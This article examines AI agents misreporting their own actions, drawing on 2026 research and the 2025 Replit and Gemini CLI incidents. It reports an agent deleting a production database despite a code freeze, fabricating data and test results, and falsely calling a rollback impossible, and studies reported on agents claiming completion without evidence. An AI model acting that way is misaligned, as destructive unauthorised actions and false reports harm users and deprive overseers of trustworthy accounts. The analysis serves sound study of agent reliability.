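# Incidents where AI agents misreported the state they had changed

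## What does it mean for an agent to misreport what it changed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses commands or other tools, runs them, and acts on the results. People give agents jobs such as repairing software, changing database records or sorting files, but the people rarely follow each step, so the agent's account often becomes the main record of what changed (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*).

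An agent's account of what it changed is sometimes false. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production database (the live system that real users depend on) and said a rollback was impossible. The user tried one and it worked, as Jack Vanlightly recounted on a software blog. Within days, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, lost another user's files.

A work report is an agent's account of its work, whether given during a task, at the end, or in answer to a question. State is what files, records, settings and running services contain at a given moment. A misreport is a false statement in a work report about actions, the resulting state or the chance of recovery, whether or not the agent could have known it was false.

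### How an agent comes to know what it did

A language model only produces text. To delete a file, it has to write a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and gives the details, such as a shell command or a database query. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The software around the model sends it the user's message and a list of tools, and the model responds with a tool call. The software runs the operation and sends the output back as text, along with the conversation so far. The model then writes another call or its final answer.

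The model writes its work report from the trace, the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results, and never sees the disk or the database itself. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls the trace the record and the disk or database the world, and notes that nothing forces the record to be correct. In one of the paper's benchmarks, agents looked up values and stored them in a grid. Agents declared 1,074 runs done, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts were accurate in that the system had stored what the agent sent. On a second benchmark, all 72 successful writes took effect, which suggests that outright false receipts are not the usual problem.

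When a false receipt does occur, the model is less likely to complete its task. The same researchers froze agents just after a database write, restored the database to its earlier state, and let a model carry on. If the record contained a message that the write had failed, which was now true, the model completed the whole task 45% of the time. If the record still contained the original success message, which was now false, the model did so 28% of the time.

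On the command line, the most common report of a command's result is its exit status, a number the command returns when it ends. Zero means success and anything else means failure, according to GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash shell manual. But each command defines success for itself. By default, the Linux command for moving files replaces any file with the same name at the destination and keeps a backup only if asked, according to the manual page for GNU's *mv*. One option makes it skip those files instead. Neither overwriting nor skipping counts as a failure, so an agent that checks only for a zero can't tell whether the command moved a file safely, destroyed another file, or left the file where it was.

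The obvious remedy is a read-after-write check, in which the agent reads the system straight after a change to confirm that it took place. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built websites that sometimes returned a success message while changing nothing on the server. Six agents encountered these false messages in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a mock shopping site, received the false confirmation, and reported the task complete without opening the order's status page, which would have exposed the problem.

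Agents can still misreport a change after reading the state back. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to a named storage site and confirm that it had arrived. Of 56 trials with no injected fault, 21 ended in a false report of completion, and in 20 of those 21 the agent had read something back first. In six of the 20, the read showed nothing at the target and the agent reported success anyway. In five, the agent mistook the successful submission of a transfer job for the arrival of the data, and in four it checked the total size of the parent folder instead of the file. In the remaining five, the file did arrive, but after the 30-second deadline, so those reports were false only by the study's deadline. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) offers a sound working rule that an operation with an uncertain effect stays pending until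 something has inspected the state.

### Three kinds of misreport

A work report can be wrong about three different things. The examples here are invented.

- The action, or what the agent did: "I ran the full test suite," when it ran one file of tests.
- The resulting state, or what now exists: "The customers table has 5,000 rows," when it has 4,200.
- Recoverability, or whether, from where and up to what point in time lost data can come back: "The old version is gone for good," when last night's backup holds it.

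An agent can wrongly tell a user that lost data is recoverable, which leads them to put off recovering it, or that it is unrecoverable, which leads them not to try.

Misreporting a change is different from causing damage. An agent can delete the wrong table and accurately report that it did. An agent can also misreport its work without damaging anything. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found agents that looked around a set of simulated personal apps, changed nothing, and claimed to have finished. The annotation instructions for *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without any attacker involved, call for labeling an action and the later report of it separately. In one of its examples, three file uploads succeed and two fail, but the agent reports all five as uploaded.

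*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws the same distinction in its classification of 547 safety incidents from the public bug trackers of coding tools. It labels 134 as destructive operations, 86 as unsupported claims to have done something, 53 as forged evidence and 50 as false assurance, and an incident can have several labels. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any existing code. The agent modified a configuration file, and when the developer objected, it claimed to have reverted the change, which was still there. The edit was damage, but the claim to have reverted it would have been a misreport even if the edit had been harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas call such claims "deception" but use the word to describe the visible output, not the model's intent, and "misreport" doesn't imply lying either.

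When the evidence is thin, as it often is, it matters whether a claim is false or only unsupported. A false claim conflicts with the facts, while an unsupported claim is one that the available records do not establish, though it may still be true. Yang and colleagues give examples of both from real coding sessions. One agent added four files to a list of pending tasks and falsely reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory listing showed 10. Another agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line about 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and announced "All clean." That line showed that the checker had run, but not that it had found no problems. A later run did find a formatting error, but even if it had found none, the announcement would have been unsupported when the agent made it. The researchers left 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected unresolved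 because the records did not show what the state had been.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, counting an agent as overclaiming only when evidence in its own context contradicts its final response. An agent that believed a forged success message would not be overclaiming by this test, even though it told its user something false. The broader term "misreporting" covers such cases, which makes it more useful for asking what the user needed to see.

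### What a change manifest contains

A change manifest is a list of everything a task created, altered, deleted or sent, drawn from system records and not from the agent's account. Each entry has six fields:

- Operation: create, alter, move, overwrite, delete or send.
- Exact target: the full path, database and table, or server, so that nobody can mistake a test copy for the live system.
- Before value: what the target held before the operation, or a fingerprint of it.
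- After value: what it held afterwards.
- Source of the record: which system produced the entry, and when.
- Means of recovery: a backup, snapshot or undo command, with the point in time it reaches back to, or a plain "none found".

Separate tools already provide much of this. Debezium, which emits an event for each change to a database, captures every committed insertion, update and deletion of a row in PostgreSQL. Each event has fields for the operation, the row before and after the change, and the database and table it came from, according to a field reference by the software vendor Conduktor. For cloud infrastructure, the planning tool Terraform can output its intended changes in machine-readable form, with the full address of each target, according to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*. Only the recovery field is missing from both formats. Nobody is known to have kept a full manifest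 in the incidents of 2025 and 2026, so any account of what one would have shown is an inference.

The word "everything" in the definition does a lot of work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent that changes invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The update succeeds, but a rule inside the database also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Reading the invoice back confirms the payment status and misses the extra record. If A is the set of approved changes and E the set of actual ones, then

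A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = A + {insert notification for 4711}

and the two do not match. Their system, EffectMatch, also has a verdict for the case where it cannot establish that E is complete, which seems wise, since a long list is not necessarily a full one. (Their "Effect Manifest" is a different document from a change manifest: it states in advance what an operation may change.) Ordinary testing tends to miss side effects like the notification. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) concedes that its scoring checks whether the requested state exists and not whether anything else changed. On 465 tasks that asked only for information, its command-line agent nevertheless wrote something in nine.

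An invented example shows the fields at work. A user asks an agent to put three files into a folder called archive: January's report, February's report and a summary. Both reports have the name report.txt, in different folders. The agent issues three separate move commands, each returns zero, and the agent writes "moved 3 files". The software that runs its commands has listed the folders before and after each one, and produces this:

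| Operation | Exact target | Before | After | Source of the record | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | february/report.txt to archive/report.txt | At the old path | At the new path | Folder listings | Move it back |
| Move | march/summary.txt to archive/summary.txt | At the old path | At the new path | Folder listings | Move it back |
| Overwrite | archive/report.txt | January's report | February's report | Folder listings | None found |

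The archive holds two files, and the third is gone. "Moved 3 files" is defensible as a description of the agent's actions, because three move commands did run, but it is false as a description of the resulting state. If the agent adds that the user can always move the files back, it also misreports recoverability. A lazy read-after-write check would not have helped, because the archive does contain a report.txt.

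The agent could write a table that looks the same, but the model would be composing it from the trace, which is also where "moved 3 files" came from. Any wrong receipt, or any misreading of a right one, would affect both the table and that statement. Zhang and colleagues call an arrangement in which the agent reports its own effects "self-attestation", and Smyth and colleagues conclude that agents' final responses are not reliable accounts of their actions, even when the model has the full transcript. Putting the account into a file does not make it more reliable. The agent that miscounted the pending tasks had also written its wrong total into the project's status file, where it looked like a record. Pasting in genuine output is better, but the agent can still leave out a lot when it chooses which lines to keep, as the code-checker case shows.

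The recording therefore has to happen outside the agent's control. In the check Orzechowski and colleagues built, a separate program with read-only access monitored the storage service, and an operator set the condition for success before the agent started.

### Three moments and four questions

When the user sees an entry matters as much as what it contains. Before an action runs, the software can show the exact target and what it currently holds, and the user can refuse. For a payment or an email, this may be the only time the entry is useful. Right after an action runs, a record can expose a wrong result before the agent builds on it. Some databases allow an option between these two, which EffectMatch uses. The command runs inside a transaction that the system holds open, so the system can inspect the changes and still cancel all of them. At hand-over, when the agent reports to the user,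 a manifest can correct the report and point to a backup, but it is too late to prevent any of the changes.

Four questions can then be put to any incident:

1. Which manifest entry would have contradicted the agent?
2. Which system could have produced that entry?
3. At which of the three moments would it have been available?
4. What could the user still have done at that point?

For the three files, the overwrite entry contradicts what the agent reported, and the software that ran the commands could have produced that entry from two folder listings. January's report was already at the destination before the second command ran, so the user could have been warned in time to pick another name or ask for a backup. A second later, the entry would have been just as accurate, but the user would have had to look for another copy of January's report.

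## What did Replit's agent delete, and what did it say about getting it back?

Replit's AI agent deleted a production database of business contacts, then wrongly said it could not be recovered. The database was at the center of an app that Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent over a week building in July 2025. Replit is an online platform where people describe the app they want and an agent writes and runs the code, which enthusiasts call "vibe coding". According to the technology site The Stack, the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

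Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts on X, some with screenshots of the agent's messages. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so the dates on his posts are the best guide to what happened when.

### Day by day

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates Day 4 of the project to July 13 and Day 8 to July 17, so Day 1 was July 10. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the most important posts with their dates. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates some of the same posts a day later, probably because of time zones. LatestLY's dates are safer where the two differ because they appear with the posts. Gil gives the fullest account of the first week in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase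 During Vibecoding Session*.

- **July 11:** Lemkin begins posting about a plan to build a working app in 30 days.
- **July 13 (Day 4):** By now the agent is overwriting the app unasked to fix bugs. It has also written fake reports, invented people and begun overwriting the real database with fake entries, according to Gil.
- **July 16 (Day 7):** The agent admits to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologizes for doing something Lemkin had told it not to do.
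- **July 17 (Day 8):** Lemkin complains that the agent has spent the day covering up bugs with fake data, fake reports and false results from a unit test (an automatic check of one small piece of a program). The two still finish rewriting the app's core pages. Then, during a code freeze, the agent deletes the production database.
- **July 18 (Day 9):** Lemkin posts about the deletion and the agent's admission. He adds that the agent called a rollback impossible, and that the rollback worked.
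- **July 20:** Lemkin writes that nobody can enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and reports that the agent broke a new one seconds later. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responds on X.

Nobody has published the hour of the deletion. Lemkin wrote on Day 9 that it happened at the end of the previous day, after the page rewrite. But in another post he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he discovered the loss on Day 9. A Fast Company interview piece, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also describes him returning to the project after the freeze and finding the records gone. These accounts are consistent if the agent deleted the data late on July 17 and Lemkin, who in that case may not have been watching, noticed only when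 he returned.

The code freeze was only an instruction from Lemkin to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent still had the access it needed to make them. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says in its account of the incident, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, that a true freeze is impossible within Replit's architecture.

The same account admits that SaaStr had never imagined that the preview version of the app and the live one would share a database. They did. Replit's launch post for its eventual fix opens by acknowledging that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data, as the aggregator PulseAugur shows. So an agent that was supposedly working on a draft could empty the live tables. (The Stack thought "production" a grand word for a pet project a few days old. That is fair, although Masad used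 it too.)

### What the agent told Lemkin

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and confessed in a bulleted list. Asked to rate the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100.

The press has quoted or described these statements:

| What the agent said | Kind | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
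| Unit test results, July 17 | Misreport of an action or of the resulting state | Lemkin, who says they were false; the wording is not public |
| Reports and records about people, from July 13 | Misreport of the resulting state | Lemkin, who says the people did not exist |
| It deleted the database without permission | True in substance | Nothing; Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
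| It ran the command "npm run db:push" | Unsupported claim about an action | Nothing, but nothing outside the confession supports it |
| It destroyed 1,206 executive and "1,196+" company records | Unsupported claim about the resulting state | Nothing, but no independent count exists in public |
| It destroyed months of work | Probable misreport of the resulting state | The project was on its ninth day |
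| Replit's rollback did not cover databases | Misreport of recoverability | Replit's documentation, and the rollback itself |
| It had destroyed all database versions | Misreport of an action and of recoverability | The rollback itself |

The agent's "months of work" line is the sort of thing people write in apologies. Lemkin may have spent months collecting contacts before he started, but the app itself was nine days old. Tom's Hardware and Fortune both quoted the line without comment.

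Lemkin also said that the agent hid the deletion. None of the messages published in the press denies the deletion, and the earliest one about it is an admission. In a later podcast recap on SaaStr, Lemkin complained that agents hide what they did and "use passive voice", as this one had with him. His complaint suggests evasive wording more than a flat denial, but without the full exchange, nobody can tell whether the agent misreported the deletion or just failed to mention it until he asked.

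The agent's two statements about recovery are clearer, but they are hard to reconcile. It said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. If the first statement was true, it is not obvious which versions the agent could have destroyed. Masad later explained that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. This would account for the first statement, which is about a product feature. It explains much less about the second, which is about the agent's own actions, because documentation would not cover those.

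### What Replit's documentation said about rollback

According to Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything after it, including "any database changes" and the agent's conversation context.

The same passage says that the rollback affects the "entire development environment" and does not mention production, so a careful reader might still have doubted that it would restore the live data. But Lemkin's app had only one database for development and production. This design flaw let the agent reach the live records, and it also meant that the ordinary rollback button was enough to restore them.

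The feature was about two months old. A changelog entry of May 16 from Replit (2025) announced previews of old checkpoints and what the company called time travel. Replit built this on Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, explains on Neon's site how it works:

1. Neon tracks every change to the data and keeps the history, typically for up to seven days.
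2. When the user picks a checkpoint to preview, Replit asks Neon for a branch, which is a version of the database as it stood at that moment. Neon can create one instantly because it does not have to copy all the data.
3. Replit loads the code from the same checkpoint and connects it to the branch, so the user can try out the old version without touching the current database.
4. If the user decides to roll back for good, the branch replaces the current database.

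The project began on July 10, seven days before July 17. According to Soto's description, a command that emptied the tables would have become the latest change in the history. The earlier versions would have remained in Neon's storage, where a command to the app's database should not have been able to reach them. No log of this rollback is public, so this is an inference from how the product worked, but it fits with the rollback's success.

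The accounts differ on who restored the data. Gil writes that Lemkin retrieved it himself, and Fortune that he recovered it manually, while the Fast Company piece credits Replit. Both versions could be loosely true if Lemkin pressed Replit's restore button. No account gives the row counts after the restore or identifies the checkpoint, so it is unclear whether every record came back, or whether Lemkin lost some of the pages he had just rewritten.

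Lemkin posted on July 18 that the rollback had worked, but some coverage still repeated the agent's claim that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Analytics India Magazine reported that there had been no way to reverse the operation, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described a deletion "without warning or rollback".

### The 4,000 fictional people

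In a popular retelling, the agent deleted the database and then created fake user accounts to hide what it had done. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, from the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, gives the plainest version and puts the number of fake accounts at about 4,000. SFist's headline, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), also places the deletion before the cover-up.

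The dates suggest that the agent was fabricating data before the deletion. According to Gil, it was inventing people by Day 4, four days earlier. On July 17, Lemkin complained about fake data and false unit test results and said the agent was covering up bugs. TechTarget and The Register both place that complaint before the deletion.

The 4,000 figure is harder to date. The Register found it in a video that Lemkin posted to LinkedIn, in which he speaks of "a weekend of vibe hacking". The Register doesn't date the video, and the weekend could be July 12–13, before the deletion, or July 19–20, after it. But Business Insider attributed the remark about the invented people to an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC that came out on a Thursday. 20VC (2025) posted an episode with Lemkin on Thursday, July 17, at 13:59 UTC, just before 7 a.m. in California. His next appearance, in 20VC's *How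 Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025), came out on July 24, two days after LatestLY printed the 4,000 figure. So Lemkin was describing the fictional people no later than the day the agent deleted the database.

This dating depends on Business Insider having named the right podcast, because the published description of the July 17 episode does not mention invented people. Gil's Day 4 account independently supports the same order of events but does not include the number.

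The retelling therefore combines two real complaints in the wrong order. The agent did fabricate records, and Lemkin did accuse it of a cover-up, but the agent could not have invented those people to hide a deletion that had not happened yet. It is unclear whether the 4,000 are the same people Gil mentions, and the fake data of July 17 may have been a new batch. Further fabrication after the deletion can't be ruled out, although none of the dated posts mentions any.

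The account of Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters has also changed as the story has been retold. The Register quotes him as saying in the video that he told the agent eleven times "not to do this", just after the fictional people come up. SaaStr's account ties the warnings to the code freeze, and Leo's Lightbulbs later describes them as eleven orders not to touch production.

If the agent had been overwriting real entries with fake ones since Day 4, some of the 1,206 executives whose records it deleted may never have existed. No account includes a count of the genuine records among those deleted, and a rollback to a recent checkpoint would have restored any fake records along with the real ones.

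### What rests on the confession alone

Masad confirmed that Replit's agent, working in development, deleted data from the production database. The other commonly reported details, including how much data was lost, which command the agent ran and why, come from the agent's own answers.

Tom's Hardware and LatestLY both present the record counts as something the agent admitted. The second count is written as "1,196+", although a database would report an exact number, and SaaStr's account repeats it with the plus sign. Lemkin presumably copied it from the agent's message. The counts may well be right, since the agent could have seen them earlier in its trace, but nobody has published a query that produced them.

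The command, "npm run db:push", does not by itself establish what ran, because "npm run" starts whatever script a project has stored under the name that follows. Developers commonly use "db:push" for a script that changes a database's structure to match the app's code. Such a script can destroy data, for instance by dropping a table that is no longer in the code, but its purpose is not to delete records. The command could plausibly have caused the deletion. Its output would probably show whether it did, but that output is not public.

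The agent's claim that it "panicked instead of thinking" when its database queries came back empty is even weaker. A language model asked to explain an error will write an explanation that fits the question, and Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze. The empty queries also cast doubt on the rest of the confession. If the database looked empty before the agent ran the command, either the queries were faulty or the data was already gone. If it was already gone, something else had deleted it and the agent confessed to the wrong command. A row count from just before the command would have shown which explanation was right.

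Lemkin came to doubt the agent's account. He told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and that challenging it would have shown it was wrong. He probably meant that the deletion was not permanent, since Masad had already confirmed that data was deleted. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a postmortem to determine exactly what happened. Replit's follow-up post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, mentions the Lemkin incident and describes new safety features, but no postmortem with a command log is known to be public.

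### What Replit changed

On July 20, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He said Replit had worked over the weekend and begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Staging environments, where developers test a release before it goes live, were on the way, he said. The agent would also have to search Replit's documentation, and a planning or chat-only mode would let users discuss changes without risking their code. He offered Lemkin a refund. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

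Several reports listed one-click restore among the new features, but Masad said that Replit already had backups and that restoring a whole project took one click. This matches what Soto had described in May. Lemkin had not been told that the feature existed, and the agent had given him false information about it.

Replit delivered on its main promises fairly quickly. Before the end of July, it had separate databases in beta for new apps and planned to extend them to everyone. Plan mode appears in its September 5 changelog (Replit, 2025).

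As of late 2026, according to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Careless approval can still lose data. The same page warns that if someone renames a table and does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data.

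Recovery works differently too. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history of the production database, which users can restore to any second within a default window of seven days. Users can also turn on daily backups. The old checkpoint rollback now never changes the production database. According to Replit's mid-2026 documentation, *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, it didn't change the development database either unless the user selected an extra option.

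In July 2025, the agent told Lemkin that "Rollback does not support database rollbacks", which was false at the time. The same statement would be true today if it described using the checkpoint button on a production database, although the data could still be recovered another way. An agent working from old documentation could now make the opposite mistake and promise that the button will restore live data. Any statement about recovery needs to name the database and the method, and someone has to check it against the current system.

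Replit's *Plan vs build mode* now tells users that they can ask for a plan in plain language without a separate planning mode, and that they should say explicitly if they want no implementation. For code, this is close to what Lemkin had, an instruction that the agent might or might not follow. But the agent can no longer reach the live database, whether or not it follows the instruction.

### What a manifest would have shown

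Every entry below is an inference, which combines the agent's own figures with what Soto, Lemkin and Masad said about the platform.

| Field | The deletion | The fictional people |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete | Create |
| Exact target | The executive and company tables in the app's only database, which also served the live app | A table of people, probably in the same database |
| Before value | 1,206 executive rows and at least 1,196 company rows | No such rows |
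| After value | No rows in either table | About 4,000 rows |
| Source of the record | Row counts taken by Replit's software around the command, late on July 17 or overnight | The same, on or before July 17 |
| Means of recovery | The last checkpoint before the command, or Neon's history, typically reaching back seven days | Delete the rows, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint |

The first entry gives the command's effect as well as the command. An investor building his first app could have learned almost nothing from an accurate log line showing that "npm run db:push" had finished with exit status zero. Row counts are also safer here than a stream of row-by-row changes, because PostgreSQL does not emit a deletion event for each row when a command drops a whole table. A manifest that relied only on those events might have missed the loss.

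Replit would also have had to store the manifest outside the project. Soto explains that a rollback resets the project's files and the agent's memory to the chosen checkpoint. If the manifest had been among those files, the rollback would have erased it while undoing the damage, leaving the agent with no record of the deletion. If Lemkin had asked the next day whether it had ever deleted his database, it could easily have said no.

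The entry could have stopped the deletion only if it had appeared before the command ran, naming the live database as the target and showing the two row counts falling to zero. Replit could have produced it by first running the command on a Neon branch and counting the rows there. Replit already used branches to let people try old versions safely, and its 2026 publishing process does something similar with a copy of production. If the confession is accurate about the empty queries, the "before" counts would also have contradicted the agent's belief that the database was empty.

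Showing Lemkin the manifest entry would not have been enough, especially if he had stepped away. Replit's software would have had to hold the command until he approved it, which would have enforced the freeze he had requested. Denying the agent write access to production does the same with less effort and no manifest. Replit chose that fix, and it was the better one for this incident.

The same entry, made right after the command, would have come too late to prevent the deletion. But Lemkin would have learned of the loss at once, without having to discover it himself and get the agent to admit it. Any attempt by the agent to hide the loss would have been pointless, and Lemkin could have rolled back before doing any more work on the app.

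The last field alone would have been enough to correct the false claim about recovery. Replit had the list of checkpoints and Neon had the history, so the platform could have supplied that field before the command, after it, or when the agent reported to Lemkin. It would have contradicted both of the agent's statements about rollback, and Lemkin could have restored the data immediately. He restored it within about a day anyway, so the benefit to him would have been limited.

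That was fortunate for him, because the history went back only seven days, and the last good version of the contacts would have expired around July 24 or 25. If a user had believed the agent and spent the week re-entering records by hand, a late rollback would have erased the new entries, and once the window closed, the original records could no longer have been restored from the history.

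## What happened to the files Gemini CLI said it had moved?

The files ended up at the top level of the C: drive. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to move them into a new folder. The agent reported success, but later said it had lost the files for good. Gupta published a post-mortem explaining how he believed Windows had destroyed them, and found them only afterwards.

The evidence for this is second-hand. In a comment on his own GitHub bug report, Gupta wrote that he had found "these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search" and apologized for the alarm. Somebody quoted the comment, with a link, at the end of a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. Gupta had little reason to invent a correction that embarrassed him, and the location fits the rest of the session much better than his original explanation does. But he didn't list what he found, so it is unclear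 whether every file and subfolder was there, or whether they were loose on the drive or inside a folder.

The correction has not spread widely. As of June 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1178* still described the agent as overwriting all but one file, and a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) still referred to "irreversible data loss".

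### The session, command by command

Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. He described himself to readers as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding" rather than a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He had a folder of experiments with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and wanted to see how Gemini CLI compared.

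The AI Incident Database dates the session to July 21 and links to what appears to be a full transcript. That is a better record than the Replit case has. The press reports and the Hacker News discussion give this order of events:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was in to "AI CLI experiments", and to move all the existing files in it to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent said it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
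3. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, which in this case was the desktop. No error came back.
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, in which the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder.
5. It looked at the original folder, found that the files had gone but the subfolders had not, and moved the subfolders separately. (On Windows, an asterisk in this command covers files only, as one commenter pointed out.)
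6. It treated the moves as successful and told Gupta so.
7. Gupta looked for the new folder on the desktop and could not find it. The original folder was empty.
8. He asked the agent to undo the move. It searched for the folder, failed to find it, and confessed.

The agent wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and cited its "gross incompetence". It said that mkdir had "likely failed silently" and that the later moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It also said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and it declared the data lost and the failure "irreversible".

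### Gupta's explanation

Gupta's post-mortem started from the agent's guess that mkdir had failed. If the destination of a move doesn't exist, he explained, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file. With several files, this would have happened:

1. Windows renames the first file to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. It gives the second file the same name, which overwrites the first.
3. This continues until only the last file is left.

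WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeated this explanation as fact, while Mashable attributed it to the blog post.

Gupta was more cautious than the coverage. He warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had written the analysis with the help of AI. He said he would like to hear from experts, and many people on Hacker News responded.

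### The objections

The most damaging objection is that Windows doesn't behave as Gupta described. The commenters Ukv and layer8 wrote that a wildcard move to a missing folder stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Ukv added that mkdir doesn't fail silently.

The second problem is that overwriting would have left one file behind, named "anuraag_xyz project" and with no extension, but no such file was found. Gupta wrote that it would be in the original folder. Another commenter tested this and concluded that he must have meant the parent folder, since the path begins with two dots. The agent described the original folder as empty, and a commenter who had gone through the session's output found no file or folder of that name on the desktop, which was the parent folder.

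Gupta had also cited Microsoft's documentation page for the move command as the source for the renaming behavior, but three commenters could not find that behavior described there. One of them suspected that a chatbot had written the passage, a reasonable suspicion given Gupta's disclosure.

One of the weaker objections is that Windows normally asks for confirmation before a move overwrites a file. One commenter posted the prompt from his own machine. But layer8 noted that the prompt doesn't appear when the command runs from a batch file (a stored list of commands) and suggested that the agent may have worked that way, so the absence of a prompt doesn't rule out overwriting.

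The commenters also contradicted one another. A user called llm_nerd insisted that a wildcard move to a missing folder creates the folder, and called this easy to verify, but posted no output. Ukv and layer8 agreed on the exact wording of an error message. Others showed that Linux refuses to move several files to a missing folder but will rename a single file, and this may be where the confusion began. The renaming Gupta described does happen with one file, but he wrongly extended it to many.

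Nobody in the discussion posted the results of running the whole sequence through Gemini CLI. Google did not respond to Mashable before publication, and there is no known explanation from the tool's developers.

### A worked example

A small invented case shows what each explanation predicts. A folder called "work" sits on the desktop and holds three files, a, b and c, and a subfolder called "sub". An agent working inside it runs three commands:

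- `mkdir "..\new"`
- `move * "..\new"`
- `move sub "..\new"`

The table is based on the assumptions that Windows won't move a folder to a name already used by a file, and that moving a single folder to a destination that doesn't exist renames the folder.

| Explanation | "work" after the second command | "work" at the end | What is new on the desktop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything worked | sub | Empty | A folder, new, with a, b, c and sub inside |
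| mkdir failed and the files overwrote each other | sub | sub | A file, new, with the contents of c |
| mkdir failed and the wildcard move aborted | a, b, c and sub | a, b and c | A folder, new, which is sub under another name |
| mkdir created the folder somewhere else | sub | Empty | Nothing |
| The tool deleted the files instead of moving them | sub | Empty | Nothing |
| **Observed in Gupta's session** | Subfolders only | Empty | Nothing |

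Gupta's explanation matches the second column but not the other two. An aborted move fits even less well. Windows should abort the move if mkdir has failed, but that would have left the files where they were, and they didn't stay there. Together, these mismatches cast doubt on the agent's original guess that mkdir failed. The command probably worked, because otherwise the wildcard move should have failed too.

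If llm_nerd were right that the move creates the destination folder when it doesn't exist, the desktop would look as it does in the first row. Llm_nerd suggested that the agent lost track of where it had put the folder and searched in the wrong place. That could explain the agent's failed search, but Gupta looked on the desktop himself.

Listing the two folders again could not have shown which of the last two explanations was right, because both fit what people had seen there. A commenter called daxfohl argued for each at different times. He first suggested that the tool had detected that the destination was outside the project and deleted the files because that was at least halfway to the goal. Later he wrote that the files must be somewhere, possibly in the root folder. Ukv also thought that mkdir had succeeded in an unexpected place, but guessed Gemini's own program folder. Gupta settled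 the question the only way possible, by searching the rest of the drive.

### How the files could have reached the C: drive

Nobody has publicly established why the files went there. The asterisk matched the right files, so the command was running in the right folder and only the destination was wrong. The most likely cause is the quotation marks around the path.

The folder's name contains a space, so the path needs quotation marks, which the agent supplied. In 2025, Gemini CLI ran each Windows command through cmd.exe, the old Windows command interpreter, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*. This can cause problems for programs built on Node.js, as Gemini CLI is. GitHub's *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (2026), a bug fix for an unrelated program, explains that Node.js puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark to protect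 it, but cmd.exe treats the backslash as an ordinary character.

If that happened to Gupta's command, the path would have changed like this:

- The agent wrote `"..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
- cmd.exe received `\"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`.
- Without the quotation marks, that is `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`.

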